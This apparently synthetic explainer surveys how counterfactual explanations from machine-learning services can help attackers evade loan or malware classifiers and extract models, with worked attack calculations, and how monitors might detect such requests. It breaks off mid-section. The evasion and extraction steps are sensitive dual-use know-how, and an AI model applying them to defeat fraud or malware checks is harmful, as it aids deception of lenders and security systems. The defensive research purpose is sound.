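# Detecting the Use of Counterfactual Explanations to Evade a Classifier

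## Counterfactual explanations and how they can serve an attacker

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to an automated decision system would have to differ for the system to reach another decision. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the bank would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the source of this example, proposes giving such explanations to everyone affected by an automated decision, so that they can understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better one. People can do all three without knowing how the system works inside.

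The same information is useful to someone who wants to deceive the system. A fraudster who learns which entries on a form would have led to approval can enter them. A malware writer who learns which properties of a file caused a scanner to block it can change those properties and keep the harmful part. Detecting this misuse means working out from the requests sent to an explanation service that someone is using the answers to deceive the classifier. This is difficult mainly because honest users ask the same questions.

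### Classifiers and explanation services

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as "malicious" or "benign", or "approve" or "refuse". The input is a list of features, such as income, number of open loans or file size. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's decision changes. With two features, it can be drawn as a line between approvals and refusals.

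An explanation service returns a decision and some explanation of it. Companies that rent out machine-learning models increasingly build counterfactuals into their programming interfaces, according to *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025). The client is the account or party that sends requests to the service. It need not be the person the request describes or the person who profits from the answer. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, therefore distinguishes between the client, the data subject and the adversary. For example, a loan broker may send requests on behalf of a hundred customers, and an adversary may get the answers from someone else without sending any requests.

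Besides counterfactuals, the common kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a decision. The two dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature a signed number for how much it moved the prediction away from the average prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of the input and reports that model's weights. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that SHAP's numbers contain no explicit information about where along a feature the decision changes. LIME does attach a range of values to each weight, but by default the edges of the ranges are quartiles of the background data, which an attacker with similar data can compute on their own. A counterfactual reveals more about where the decision changes because it is itself an input on the other side of the boundary, usually only just across.

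### The nearest input with a different decision

Freiesleben (2020) defines counterfactuals in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Let x be the submitted input, f the classifier and d a measure of distance between inputs. A counterfactual to x is an input c that minimizes d(c, x) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x). When there are several classes, the person usually wants a particular one, and the condition becomes that f(c) equals that class.

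Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, a and b, which might be income and savings in some convenient unit:

score = 0.6a + 0.8b − 5

The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0, so the decision boundary is the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 5. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 1.8 + 1.6 − 5 = −1.6 and is refused. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of the weights (0.6, 0.8). Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, each unit moved in that direction raises the score by exactly 1. The applicant therefore has to move 1.6 units, which adds 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 to a and 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 to b. The nearest counterfactual is (3.96, 3.28), where the score is exactly 0.

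For the same applicant, a feature attribution method such as SHAP would assign −1.2 to a and −1.6 to b, if the average applicant is (5, 4) and the two features vary independently. Each value is the feature's weight times the applicant's difference from the average. The applicant learns that b lowered the score more than a did, but not directly what value of either would have been enough.

Real classifiers rarely have straight boundaries, so a service has to search for the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where x′ is the candidate input, y′ is the desired output and λ is the weight given to the output error. They solve for x′, increase λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can lead to different solutions, and a service can return several of them as alternatives.

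The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual the applicant receives. Wachter and colleagues divide the absolute change in each feature by how widely that feature varies in the data, then add up the results. This measure tends to select counterfactuals that change few features, which people find easier to understand and follow. If a and b vary equally widely, the point (3.96, 3.28) is at a distance of 0.96 + 1.28 = 2.24, whereas (3, 4) also reaches the boundary at a distance of only 2. The applicant would then receive an explanation that changes only b.

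A counterfactual can be close to the original input and change few features, yet still be unusable. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1 and used straight-line distance, the search returned impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting the distance for the spread of each feature kept the grades in a sensible range.

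Researchers therefore also require a counterfactual to be plausible. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that a refused applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who have repaid their loans. The changes should also be actionable, meaning that the person can make them. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts features into those a person can change directly (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score) and those that never change (a birthplace). If b were fixed in the lender's example, the nearest counterfactual would be about (5.67, 2). A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. For example, a doctoral student refused a visa may find that someone with the same record and another birthplace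 would have received one.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images that look unchanged to a person but receive an absurd label. Adversarial examples are often calculated in the way described above. Wachter and colleagues cite DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Applied to the lender's formula, DeepFool's basic step also moves (3, 2) to (3.96, 3.28). In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and upper bounds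 on how far apart their solutions can be.

Researchers disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues noted that adversarial methods tend to make small changes to many features and often produce images unlike any real one. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. A change of income can be described in words to the person concerned, unlike a slight shift in a thousand pixels.

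Freiesleben disagrees, giving the example of a hypothetical image classifier that is always right. One can still compute counterfactuals for it, for instance by altering a picture of a 3 until it becomes a 9 and is classified as one, but it has no adversarial examples because nothing fools it. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with another decision, whereas an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's needs.

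Freiesleben's criterion seems right for a lender or a virus scanner, where the harm comes from wrong decisions. However, whether the lender misclassifies the application (3.96, 3.28) depends on the person who files it, so someone watching requests cannot tell from the two numbers alone. Freiesleben does not want a definition to depend on anyone's intentions, but purpose still matters indirectly, because what a person does with the answer determines whether the resulting approval is a mistake.

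### Honest recourse and evasion

Recourse is the legitimate use of a counterfactual, in which a person changes their situation to obtain a better decision. Evasion is altering an input so that the classifier misjudges it while the input keeps its harmful purpose. Suppose two applicants start at (3, 2), request an explanation, receive (3.96, 3.28) and apply again with exactly those values. The applicant who has earned and saved more in the meantime is using recourse, while the one who has only typed in new numbers is evading the classifier.

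*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. Recourse changes an applicant's true features, and with them the probability of repayment, while manipulation changes only the reported features, which are all the lender sees. After learning what recourse is offered, each refused applicant takes the recommended action if it costs less than lying and less than approval is worth, lies if lying costs less, and does nothing if both cost too much. An applicant may therefore have no plan to lie when requesting an explanation.

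A person can also lie using an explanation that someone else requested. Chen and colleagues let applicants publish successful profiles, as people do on forums about loans and university admissions, and let others copy them. Published counterfactuals are especially tempting to copy because they are close to the decision boundary, so copying them requires a smaller lie.

How useful a counterfactual is to an attacker also depends on which features it changes. In Freiesleben's example, a woman turned down by a bank could raise her salary and pay off a loan, or she could claim two more pets than she owns, which the bank probably won't check. She could also buy two pets, which would make her form true but her chance of repaying no better. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this acceptance without improvement and argue that recommending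 such an action amounts to recommending that the applicant fool the predictor. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods typically optimise only for a changed prediction, which leaves room for this kind of gaming. A service can therefore give evasive advice to people who had no intention of cheating.

Malicious software is more like the purchased pets than the false salary. Its author actually changes the file, and the scanner measures the new features correctly, but the file is still harmful. A developer whose harmless program the scanner blocked by mistake might request the same explanation and make the same edit, and then the new decision would be right.

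The difference between a genuine change and a false report sometimes shows up later, outside the explanation service, because only the genuine change has effects in the world. Suppose that, among the lender's applicants, raising a by one unit normally raises b by half a unit. Someone who truly raises a from 3 to 4.6 then reaches the boundary at (4.6, 2.8), while someone who only reports the higher a is still at (4.6, 2), with a score of −0.64.

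*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to estimate the rate of misreporting. It studies Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers can gain by reporting illnesses that patients do not have. For example, a condition might add $1,000 a year to the cost of a patient's care. If an insurer reports every real case, and the patients it reports cost on average only $700 a year more than otherwise similar patients, about 30 per cent of the reports are false. The method needs comparison data from a setting where nobody had a reason to misreport. It estimates a rate for each insurer but does not identify individual false reports, so a lender could use it to detect evasion but not to identify the clients responsible.

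### Two routes to evasion

An attacker can use a counterfactual directly by submitting an input, receiving a counterfactual, and submitting a new input with those feature values. This takes very few requests, but it can fail. The attacker must produce the required values without losing the harmful function, which is easy for a web form but may be hard for a program. A counterfactual also tends to lie so close to the boundary that a small error can change the decision. If the lender's form cuts entries off after one decimal, (3.96, 3.28) becomes (3.9, 3.2), the score falls to −0.1, and the lender refuses again, even if the applicant is honest.

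Counterfactuals are more useful to honest people when they change few entries and keep the new values plausible. These requirements also make it easier for an attacker to use a counterfactual directly, because there are fewer entries to falsify and a reviewer is less likely to notice the false values.

The other route is to collect many counterfactuals and practise on a surrogate, a copy of the model trained on its answers to queries. Training this copy is called model extraction. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of the security problems of explanation methods, describes three steps: the attacker gathers or invents a set of inputs, sends them to the service, and trains a model on the answers. Counterfactuals speed this up because each one marks a place where the model's decision boundary runs.

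The lender's formula is an extreme case, because an attacker can work out the whole rule from one answer if they know that the boundary is a straight line and that the service uses straight-line distance. The step from (3, 2) to (3.96, 3.28) is then at right angles to the boundary and ends on it. The line through that end point at right angles to the step is 0.96a + 1.28b = 8, and dividing by 1.6 gives the lender's rule, 0.6a + 0.8b = 5. A curved boundary in many dimensions takes more answers, and how many has to be found by experiment.

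Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same decision as the original model. A surrogate that matches the original on 930 of 1,000 test inputs has a fidelity of 93 per cent. Once attackers have a good surrogate, they run all further trials on their own computers, and the service receives only the finished input. That input may still fail if the two models give different decisions on it. An attacker can allow for this by moving the input further past the decision boundary than necessary, for example to (4.26, 3.68), which scores 0.5 on the lender's formula instead of 0. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further from the boundary transfer better between models.

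Some people copy a model for reasons other than evading it. Pachl and colleagues give the example of an attacker who steals a credit-scoring model to undercut the advantage of the company that built it. Evidence of extraction is therefore weaker evidence of evasion, though the model's owner may want to know about both.

### How to judge a monitor

A monitor is any procedure that examines requests and raises an alarm when they look like an attack. It may judge each request by itself, or it may store earlier requests and judge each new one against them. The second approach, called stateful detection, may detect a series of individually harmless requests. A service can also prepare for model theft by watermarking its explanations, which means making small deliberate changes to them that leave a testable trace in any model trained on them.

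Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients, or of honest requests, that raise one, and a published rate means little unless it is clear which the researchers counted. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks. It depends on how common attacks are, so a monitor can do well on the other two measures and still have low precision. Suppose a service has 10,000 honest clients and 10 attackers, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The monitor raises alarms on 9 attackers and 100 honest clients, so its precision is about 8 per cent.

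## What an attacker needs to ask, and which requests a monitor sees

A monitor can detect an attack only through the requests it watches. An attacker who uses a counterfactual directly may send a single request, someone who trains a surrogate sends hundreds or thousands, and someone who gets explanations from another person sends none.

### Evasion with few requests

In the lender's example, an applicant at (3, 2) asks for an explanation, receives the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) and falsely reports those figures in a new application. The explanation service sees only one request, identical to an honest applicant's. The false application goes to the lending system, which may be a separate service with its own records. To connect the request to the application, the operator has to store the counterfactual each client received and compare it with later applications. Even an exact match could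 come from either an applicant who lied or one who followed the advice.

Evasion can take more requests when the attacker can't produce the values a counterfactual recommends. For example, the recommended file size might be too small for a malware writer to reach without removing the harmful part. The writer then has to ask about other versions of the file. An honest developer might send just as many requests if a scanner keeps blocking their installer.

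Magara and colleagues cite work by Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), who found that feature importance scores also reduce the number of queries an evasion attack needs.

The number of requests also depends on where one counts them. A single request for an explanation may cause the service to run its model many times, because methods such as LIME and many counterfactual searches test altered inputs. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether a published query count refers to outside requests or to runs of the model. A monitor in front of the explanation service records one request, while a monitor directly in front of the model records the service's whole search, a series of similar inputs approaching the decision boundary that looks much like an attacker's search. The operator has to label those internal runs, or the monitor will raise alarms about them.

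### Collecting answers to train a surrogate

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) measured how many answers an attacker needs to build a useful surrogate. Their targets were small neural networks trained on three public datasets. The main dataset, Adult, describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The service generated its counterfactuals with DiCE, a program that can return several different counterfactuals for the same input.

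For each input, the attacker collected the prediction and one counterfactual, then trained a surrogate on both. Each counterfactual receives the opposite decision from its input, so the training data contains both decisions equally often, even if one is rare in practice.

The researchers varied what the attacker knew about the original training data. In the best case, the attacker had real records from the same source. In the middle case, the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was, and drew each feature's value separately. In the worst case, the attacker knew nothing about the distribution and chose values evenly across the possible range. The ranges below cover results whether or not the attacker knew the network's architecture, and whether or not DiCE used the training data.

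| What the attacker knew | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 89% | 92% | 92–94% | 94–95% |
| How common each value is | 86% | 89–90% | 92% | 93–94% |
| Nothing about the distribution | 82% | 83–84% | 84–86% | 84–86% |

*Fidelity of the surrogate on the Adult data, from the experiments of Aïvodji and colleagues.*

Knowing the architecture made little difference. With real records and 1,000 queries, the attack also reached about 93 per cent fidelity on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders in Florida, and 98 per cent on a dataset of Taiwanese credit card users.

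Aïvodji and colleagues compare these percentages with the result for a surrogate trained on predictions alone, which reached only 81 per cent on Adult despite using 8,059 queries. However, that surrogate had probably learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 76.06 per cent, almost exactly the share of people in the dataset who earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that answered "$50,000 or less" for everyone would have done equally well. About 81 per cent is therefore close to what a copy can score on this dataset without learning anything. An attacker who knew nothing about the distribution did only slightly better, while one who knew how common each value was reduced the disagreements from about 19 in 100 to 7. The experiment shows that 1,000 counterfactuals are enough for a good copy, but not how many queries they save compared with a competent attack on predictions. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021),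 in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*, compared the two kinds of attack on security classifiers and, according to Oksuz and colleagues, got better copies with counterfactuals.

The three kinds of attacker that Aïvodji and colleagues simulated also send requests that look different to a monitor. Real records don't stand out individually. Features drawn separately have common values in uncommon combinations, such as a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. Values spread evenly across each feature's range look even stranger, because large capital gains appear as often as none. A monitor that looks for implausible inputs would therefore be best at catching the attackers with the worst copies of the classifier.

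A monitor learns little from the timing of the requests, because none of them depends on an earlier answer. The attacker can send them all in one batch or, as the researchers point out, divide them among several accounts. An attacker also gets more from each request if the service returns more counterfactuals. Fidelity rose when Aïvodji and colleagues increased the number per query to three, five and seven.

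### Resubmitting a counterfactual

A surrogate trained on inputs and their counterfactuals tends to put the decision boundary in the wrong place. In the lender's example, suppose the service generates counterfactuals that score 0.1 instead of 0, so that a small error does not reverse the new decision. The applicant at (3, 2) then receives the counterfactual (4.02, 3.36). A surrogate trained on only these two points, one refused and one approved, will tend to draw its boundary halfway between them, at (3.51, 2.68). The lender's score there is −0.75, so the surrogate would approve people whom the lender refuses, and an attacker relying on it would file applications that fail.

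Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, get around this by asking the service to explain its own answer. If the attacker submits (4.02, 3.36), which the lender would approve, the service returns the closest input that it would refuse by the same margin, (3.90, 3.20). The two points are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so the score is exactly 0 at their midpoint, (3.96, 3.28). Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy a linear model perfectly if both answers lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary and use the same margin. The attacker does not need to know the margin.

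No such proof exists for neural networks, so the researchers tested the method on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices. Averaged over 100 runs, its surrogates matched the original model's predictions more often than those from earlier attacks when there were few queries. The differences shrank with more queries, since enough predictions of any kind can train a good surrogate.

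This attack leaves two traces that the previous one does not. In the second request, the attacker submits the exact values the service just returned and asks how that approved input could be refused. Wang and colleagues accept that this question is uncommon in general use, although the answer can tell someone which changes to avoid. A service that explains only refusals would not answer it. Other services can compare incoming requests with the counterfactuals they recently returned. An honest client may also resubmit a counterfactual to check that it works, but normally needs only the decision, not another explanation. An attacker can avoid an exact match by changing the values slightly.

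### Recovering a linear model exactly

Some attacks recover the decision rule itself instead of training an approximation. In the two-feature example, one answer was enough because the step to the nearest counterfactual gives the boundary's orientation, and the step's end point gives its position.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this works for any number of features. A single reply reveals all 200 weights of a linear model with 200 features, except for their common scale, which does not affect decisions. The result also applies to logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, because a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the score. This matters in practice because banks often use linear models to satisfy explainability rules.

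The proof requires the exact nearest counterfactual, features that can take any numerical value, and a smooth measure of distance, such as straight-line distance, that the attacker knows. Measures that add up the absolute changes are not smooth and reveal less. With such a measure, the applicant at (3, 2) receives (3, 4). The attacker learns that this point is on the boundary and that b has at least as much weight as a, but many lines meet both conditions. For example, the lender might approve anyone with b of at least 4, or anyone for whom a + b is at least 7.

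Another request reveals the lender's boundary only if it returns a new point. An applicant at (3, 1) would receive (3, 4) again, but an applicant at (5, 1) would receive (5, 2.5), and the line through (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) is the boundary. Otto and colleagues show that, for a model with p features, p + 1 well-chosen requests are enough unless the first choice is unlucky. For 200 features, that means 201 requests instead of one. If the service also adds a safety margin of known size, their method needs an ordinary prediction request alongside each counterfactual.

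Many real services also depart from the assumptions by dividing each change by how widely the feature varies. Suppose b varies twice as widely as a and the lender's service measures straight-line distance after this adjustment. The applicant at (3, 2) then receives about (3.33, 3.75). An attacker who assumes ordinary distance would conclude that b counts more than five times as much as a, when it counts only a third more. The inferred rule would place the decision boundary correctly only at that one point.

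If the applicant cannot change b, the answer is about (5.67, 2), which is again one point on the boundary and does not give the ratio of the weights. A search that starts from random points may stop at a counterfactual that is neither the nearest nor on the boundary. Features such as occupation allow no small steps, so their counterfactuals can lie well past the boundary. If the boundary is curved, even a perfect answer describes only the part nearby. In all these cases the attacker still learns something from each answer but needs many of them, which gives a monitor more requests to examine.

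### Recovering decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether income is above £40,000, and a random forest combines many trees. The boundaries of both consist of straight pieces, each at a threshold of one feature. A nearest counterfactual therefore tends to change a feature just enough to reach a threshold. In an example from *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, two features range from 0 to 1. A request at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), returns (0.5, 0.4), so the attacker learns that the tree splits the second feature at 0.4.

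The attack splits the range there and repeats the question within each part, until all inputs within each part get the same decision. The copy then agrees with the original on every possible input. In experiments on five datasets, this took far fewer requests than the earlier exact attack on decision trees, often by orders of magnitude, even though the earlier attack was also told which branch of the tree each input ended in. The new attack also worked on random forests. Some trees still require many requests, such as one that divides two features like a chessboard, which requires at least one request per square.

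The attack needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses. Magara and colleagues note that deployed services rarely offer this. However, some services may offer something close to it by letting clients limit the changes they can make, such as saving at most another £2,000. An attacker using those limits to recover a tree would leave an unusual record, with inputs at the exact centre of their permitted ranges and ranges that fit together without overlapping. Honest applicants start from their own situation, which is rarely at the exact centre of the ranges they set.

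Some attacks work better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. When the same researchers trained surrogates on counterfactuals, the approximate ones from DiCE gave higher fidelity than the exact nearest ones, probably because they were more varied and did not all lie next to a boundary. A service that switches to approximate counterfactuals would therefore prevent attackers from recovering its model exactly, but might make it easier for them to train a surrogate.

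### Five ways to obtain an explanation

All these attackers ask the service directly. In the 25 studies they reviewed, Oksuz and colleagues found five ways to obtain an explanation. A monitor of explanation requests sees only one of these ways in full.

| Way of obtaining it | What happens | What a monitor of explanation requests sees |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The attacker sends an input and the service returns the explanation | Every request |
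| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes an explanation from the service's predictions or from a surrogate | Nothing, though the prediction requests may be visible elsewhere |
| Secondary disclosure | The attacker gets an explanation that the service produced for someone else | Only the other person's request |
| Privileged access | The attacker has access to the model or its training process | Nothing |
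| Released global artifact | The owner publishes a simpler model that imitates the classifier as a whole | Nothing |

The review covers attacks that copy a model or uncover private data, but not evasion. Its list of ways to obtain an explanation should still apply to evasion, because they don't depend on what the attacker wants the explanation for. Eight of the 25 studies used counterfactuals, and in all eight the attacker asked the service for them directly. This is encouraging for anyone running a monitor, but it only describes what researchers have chosen to test.

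Counterfactuals could also reach an attacker through secondary disclosure. Applicants might share successful profiles on forums, as in the model by Chen and colleagues, or a broker might keep the answers given to a hundred customers. The attacker cannot choose the inputs, but can still learn from the answers. For a linear model, Otto and colleagues work out which decisions follow from any collection of inputs and their counterfactuals. For example, if (3.96, 3.28) is the nearest counterfactual to (3, 2), the lender must refuse everyone less than 1.6 units from (3, 2), because otherwise a nearer counterfactual would exist. Someone who collects enough published explanations can map much of the rule without sending a request.

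The service can limit this leakage only by controlling explanations after it produces them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with restricted access, encryption, limits on how long the operator keeps them, and a log of who opens them. The log may show a theft that the record of requests cannot, but it does not help when the rightful recipient posts the explanation online.

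Attackers can also combine methods. The review describes an attack by Luo and colleagues in which the attacker first sends their own inputs to learn how SHAP values depend on them, then uses this to reconstruct another customer's private data from that customer's explanation. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A monitor would have seen only the attacker's queries in the first step.

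If an attacker has privileged access, the relevant evidence is in the company's internal access records. Once an imitation of the model is published, people can query it on their own computers as often as they like without leaving any evidence, so the owner has to judge the risk before publishing it.

### Attackers who do without the explanation service

Attackers can derive explanations themselves, so it is unclear how much an explanation service adds. Oksuz and colleagues argue that studies should compare two attackers who differ only in whether they receive explanations. Many studies also change the attack method, so their results do not isolate the effect of the explanation.

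Magara and colleagues made such a comparison for LIME and SHAP. They started from Autolycus, an earlier attack in which the attacker alters inputs already sent and uses explanations to choose the changes. Both kinds of explanation rank the features by importance, which helps the attacker choose which ones to change. LIME also gives a range of values for each feature, and the attacker can use the ends of that range to choose a new value. The researchers tested the rankings and the ranges separately on six tabular datasets and five types of model, 30 combinations in all.

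Ranking the features made no consistent difference to fidelity. On average, following SHAP's ranking was 0.16 percentage points worse than choosing features at random, and following LIME's was 0.64 points worse. The edges helped by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41 points on a crop dataset whose features are continuous measurements.

The researchers then let the attacker calculate the edges, which is possible because LIME's default quartiles do not depend on the model's decisions. In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, edges from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's. They were 0.7 points better on average, which could be chance. Often very little data was enough. For one model of the crop data, edges calculated from one example of each of the 17 crops gained 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. On a dataset of handwritten digits,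 the same approach gained 12.9 points out of a possible 18.6.

When the attacker had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges still worked better than the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. Even then, the attacker did far better with their own edges than with none.

The researchers used these findings to build Cutpurse, an attack that never requests an explanation. It calculates its own edges, adds more varied inputs and searches for the boundary between inputs that received different decisions. Its surrogates averaged 80.1 per cent fidelity over the 30 combinations, compared with 76.3 per cent for Autolycus with full LIME explanations and 69.6 per cent for Autolycus when the service withheld the edges. Cutpurse did better than Autolycus on continuous features and slightly worse on categorical features such as colour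 or marital status, where an edge between two values has no meaning.

Cutpurse sent up to 1,000 prediction requests but none to the explanation service, so a monitor limited to that service would have missed the attack. Withholding LIME's edges, or monitoring only the clients who request them, therefore gives an operator little protection against an attacker who has some suitable data. The result is limited because the attacker received the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, knew what type of model to train, and attacked only tabular classifiers, none of them neural networks.

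The comparison does not cover counterfactuals, and there is reason to expect a different result for them. Anyone with similar data can calculate quartiles, but a counterfactual depends on where the model's boundary lies, which the attacker's data does not contain. Without an explanation, the attacker has to send prediction requests to find the boundary.

An attacker who needs only one point on the boundary may need only a few prediction requests to find it. Suppose the applicant at (3, 2) knows that the lender approves people at (8, 2). By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval, they can locate the boundary at about (5.67, 2) to within 0.02 after eight requests. This is enough for a false application, but the applicant has to misstate their data by 2.67 units, compared with 1.6 for the nearest counterfactual. With many features, finding the nearest point takes more prediction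 requests, whereas a single explanation request can supply it. Closely monitoring explanation requests may therefore push some attackers towards the prediction service, where they have to send more requests but may not be monitored.

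## Checking one request at a time

The simplest monitor judges each request by itself. When a client asks for an explanation, the monitor can examine the submitted input and the counterfactual the service is about to return. When a client submits an input for a decision, the monitor can examine that input along with the classifier's score and the feature attributions. It needs no record of who sent each request, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing requests among several accounts. But two people who submit the same input produce the same evidence, whatever they intend, so the monitor can catch only attackers whose inputs differ from those of honest people.

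### The size of the suggested change

Kuppa and Le-Khac, who used counterfactuals to copy security classifiers, also proposed a rule for flagging requests that an attacker is guiding. It takes the change in each feature between the input and its counterfactual, divides it by that feature's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the feature varies), and keeps the largest result. With x for the input, c for the counterfactual and σ for the standard deviation, this is

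largest scaled change = max over all features j of |cⱼ − xⱼ| / σⱼ

Suppose the standard deviation among the lender's applicants is 1 for a and 2 for b. The applicant at (3, 2) receives the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28). The scaled change is 0.96 / 1 = 0.96 in a and 1.28 / 2 = 0.64 in b, so the result is the larger value, 0.96.

Kuppa and Le-Khac do not say what score should raise an alarm, and they did not test the rule. They also do not explain why an honest request should score differently from an attacker's. In the lender's example, the applicant who goes on to save money and the one who goes on to lie both start at (3, 2), so both score 0.96.

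For this lender, the rule only measures how far an applicant's score falls short. For each unit of shortfall, the counterfactual changes a by 0.6 and b by 0.8, or by 0.6 and 0.4 after scaling. The largest scaled change is therefore always 0.6 times the shortfall. An applicant at (1, 1) falls short by 3.6, so the largest scaled change is 2.16. If the lender treats large values as suspicious, it will flag its weakest applicants.

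If small values count as suspicious, an honest applicant can look worse than an attacker. The DualCF attack resubmits counterfactuals, which lie just across the boundary, so those requests get small values. In the lender's example, its second request, from (4.02, 3.36) to (3.90, 3.20), gets only 0.12. But an honest applicant at (3.9, 3.2), who missed approval by 0.1, gets 0.06.

The result also depends on how the service searches. One input can have many valid counterfactuals, as Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, and each gives its own value. The applicant at (3, 2) could get any of these:

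| How the service chooses the counterfactual | Counterfactual | Scaled change in a | Scaled change in b | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight line | (3.96, 3.28) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Smallest sum of changes | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortest line after scaling each feature | (3.33, 3.75) | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shortest line with b fixed | (5.67, 2) | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

An applicant who tells the service they cannot change b gets a value nearly three times as high as before, so a threshold that suits one setting would not suit another.

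### Comparing an input with ordinary data

Kuppa and Le-Khac suggest several other defences. An operator could train a second model, called an auxiliary detector, to recognise altered inputs, or use statistical tests to compare incoming inputs with clean data. An analyst could also review suspicious requests using knowledge that the classifier lacks, but reviewing every request would be too slow.

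Another suggestion is to build the classifier on features that can only raise suspicion. Many malware scanners lower a file's suspicion score when they find signs of harmlessness, so an attacker can add harmless code until the file passes. If no feature can lower the score, adding code doesn't help, and a counterfactual for a blocked file can only involve removing something, which may be the harmful part. This makes evasion harder but doesn't detect it. The scanner also loses evidence that would have cleared some honest developers' files.

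Comparing inputs with clean data can work very well when an attack produces strange inputs. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, tested this on digital watermarks, hidden patterns that identify the owner of an image. An attacker with access to a watermark detector can alter an image repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the pattern. The researchers added a check that measured how far each submitted image was from the three most similar ordinary variations of the original, such as brighter or compressed versions. If the distance was too large, the detector gave a random answer.

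The attack removed the watermark from all 50 test images without this check, and from none when the check used a suitable threshold. At that threshold, the check accepted every ordinary variation. The strictest threshold rejected 4.47 per cent of them.

A lender has a harder task than the watermark detector, which compared each image with versions of one known original. Honest applicants differ from each other in many ways. The attack images were also distorted, while explanation services try to return plausible counterfactuals. If the average applicant is (5, 4), the applicant at (3, 2) is 2 standard deviations below average in a and 1 below in b, but the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) is only 1.04 and 0.36 below. A false application with the counterfactual's figures would therefore look more ordinary than the applicant's true one.

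The check is more useful against someone who trains a surrogate on invented inputs, as the attackers without real records did in the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues.

### Inputs close to the decision boundary

Someone who searches for a decision boundary by trial and error sends more and more inputs close to it. Some watermark detectors already checked for this, and Quiring and colleagues adapted the idea to decision trees. They placed a margin around each of the tree's boundaries, set its width based on how the data were distributed there, and checked whether each query fell inside.

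The monitor measures each query individually but bases its alarm on the query history, so one query inside the margin does not raise an alarm. For each leaf, or final region of the tree, the monitor computes the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it. It raises an alarm when the average of these ratios over all leaves exceeds 0.3.

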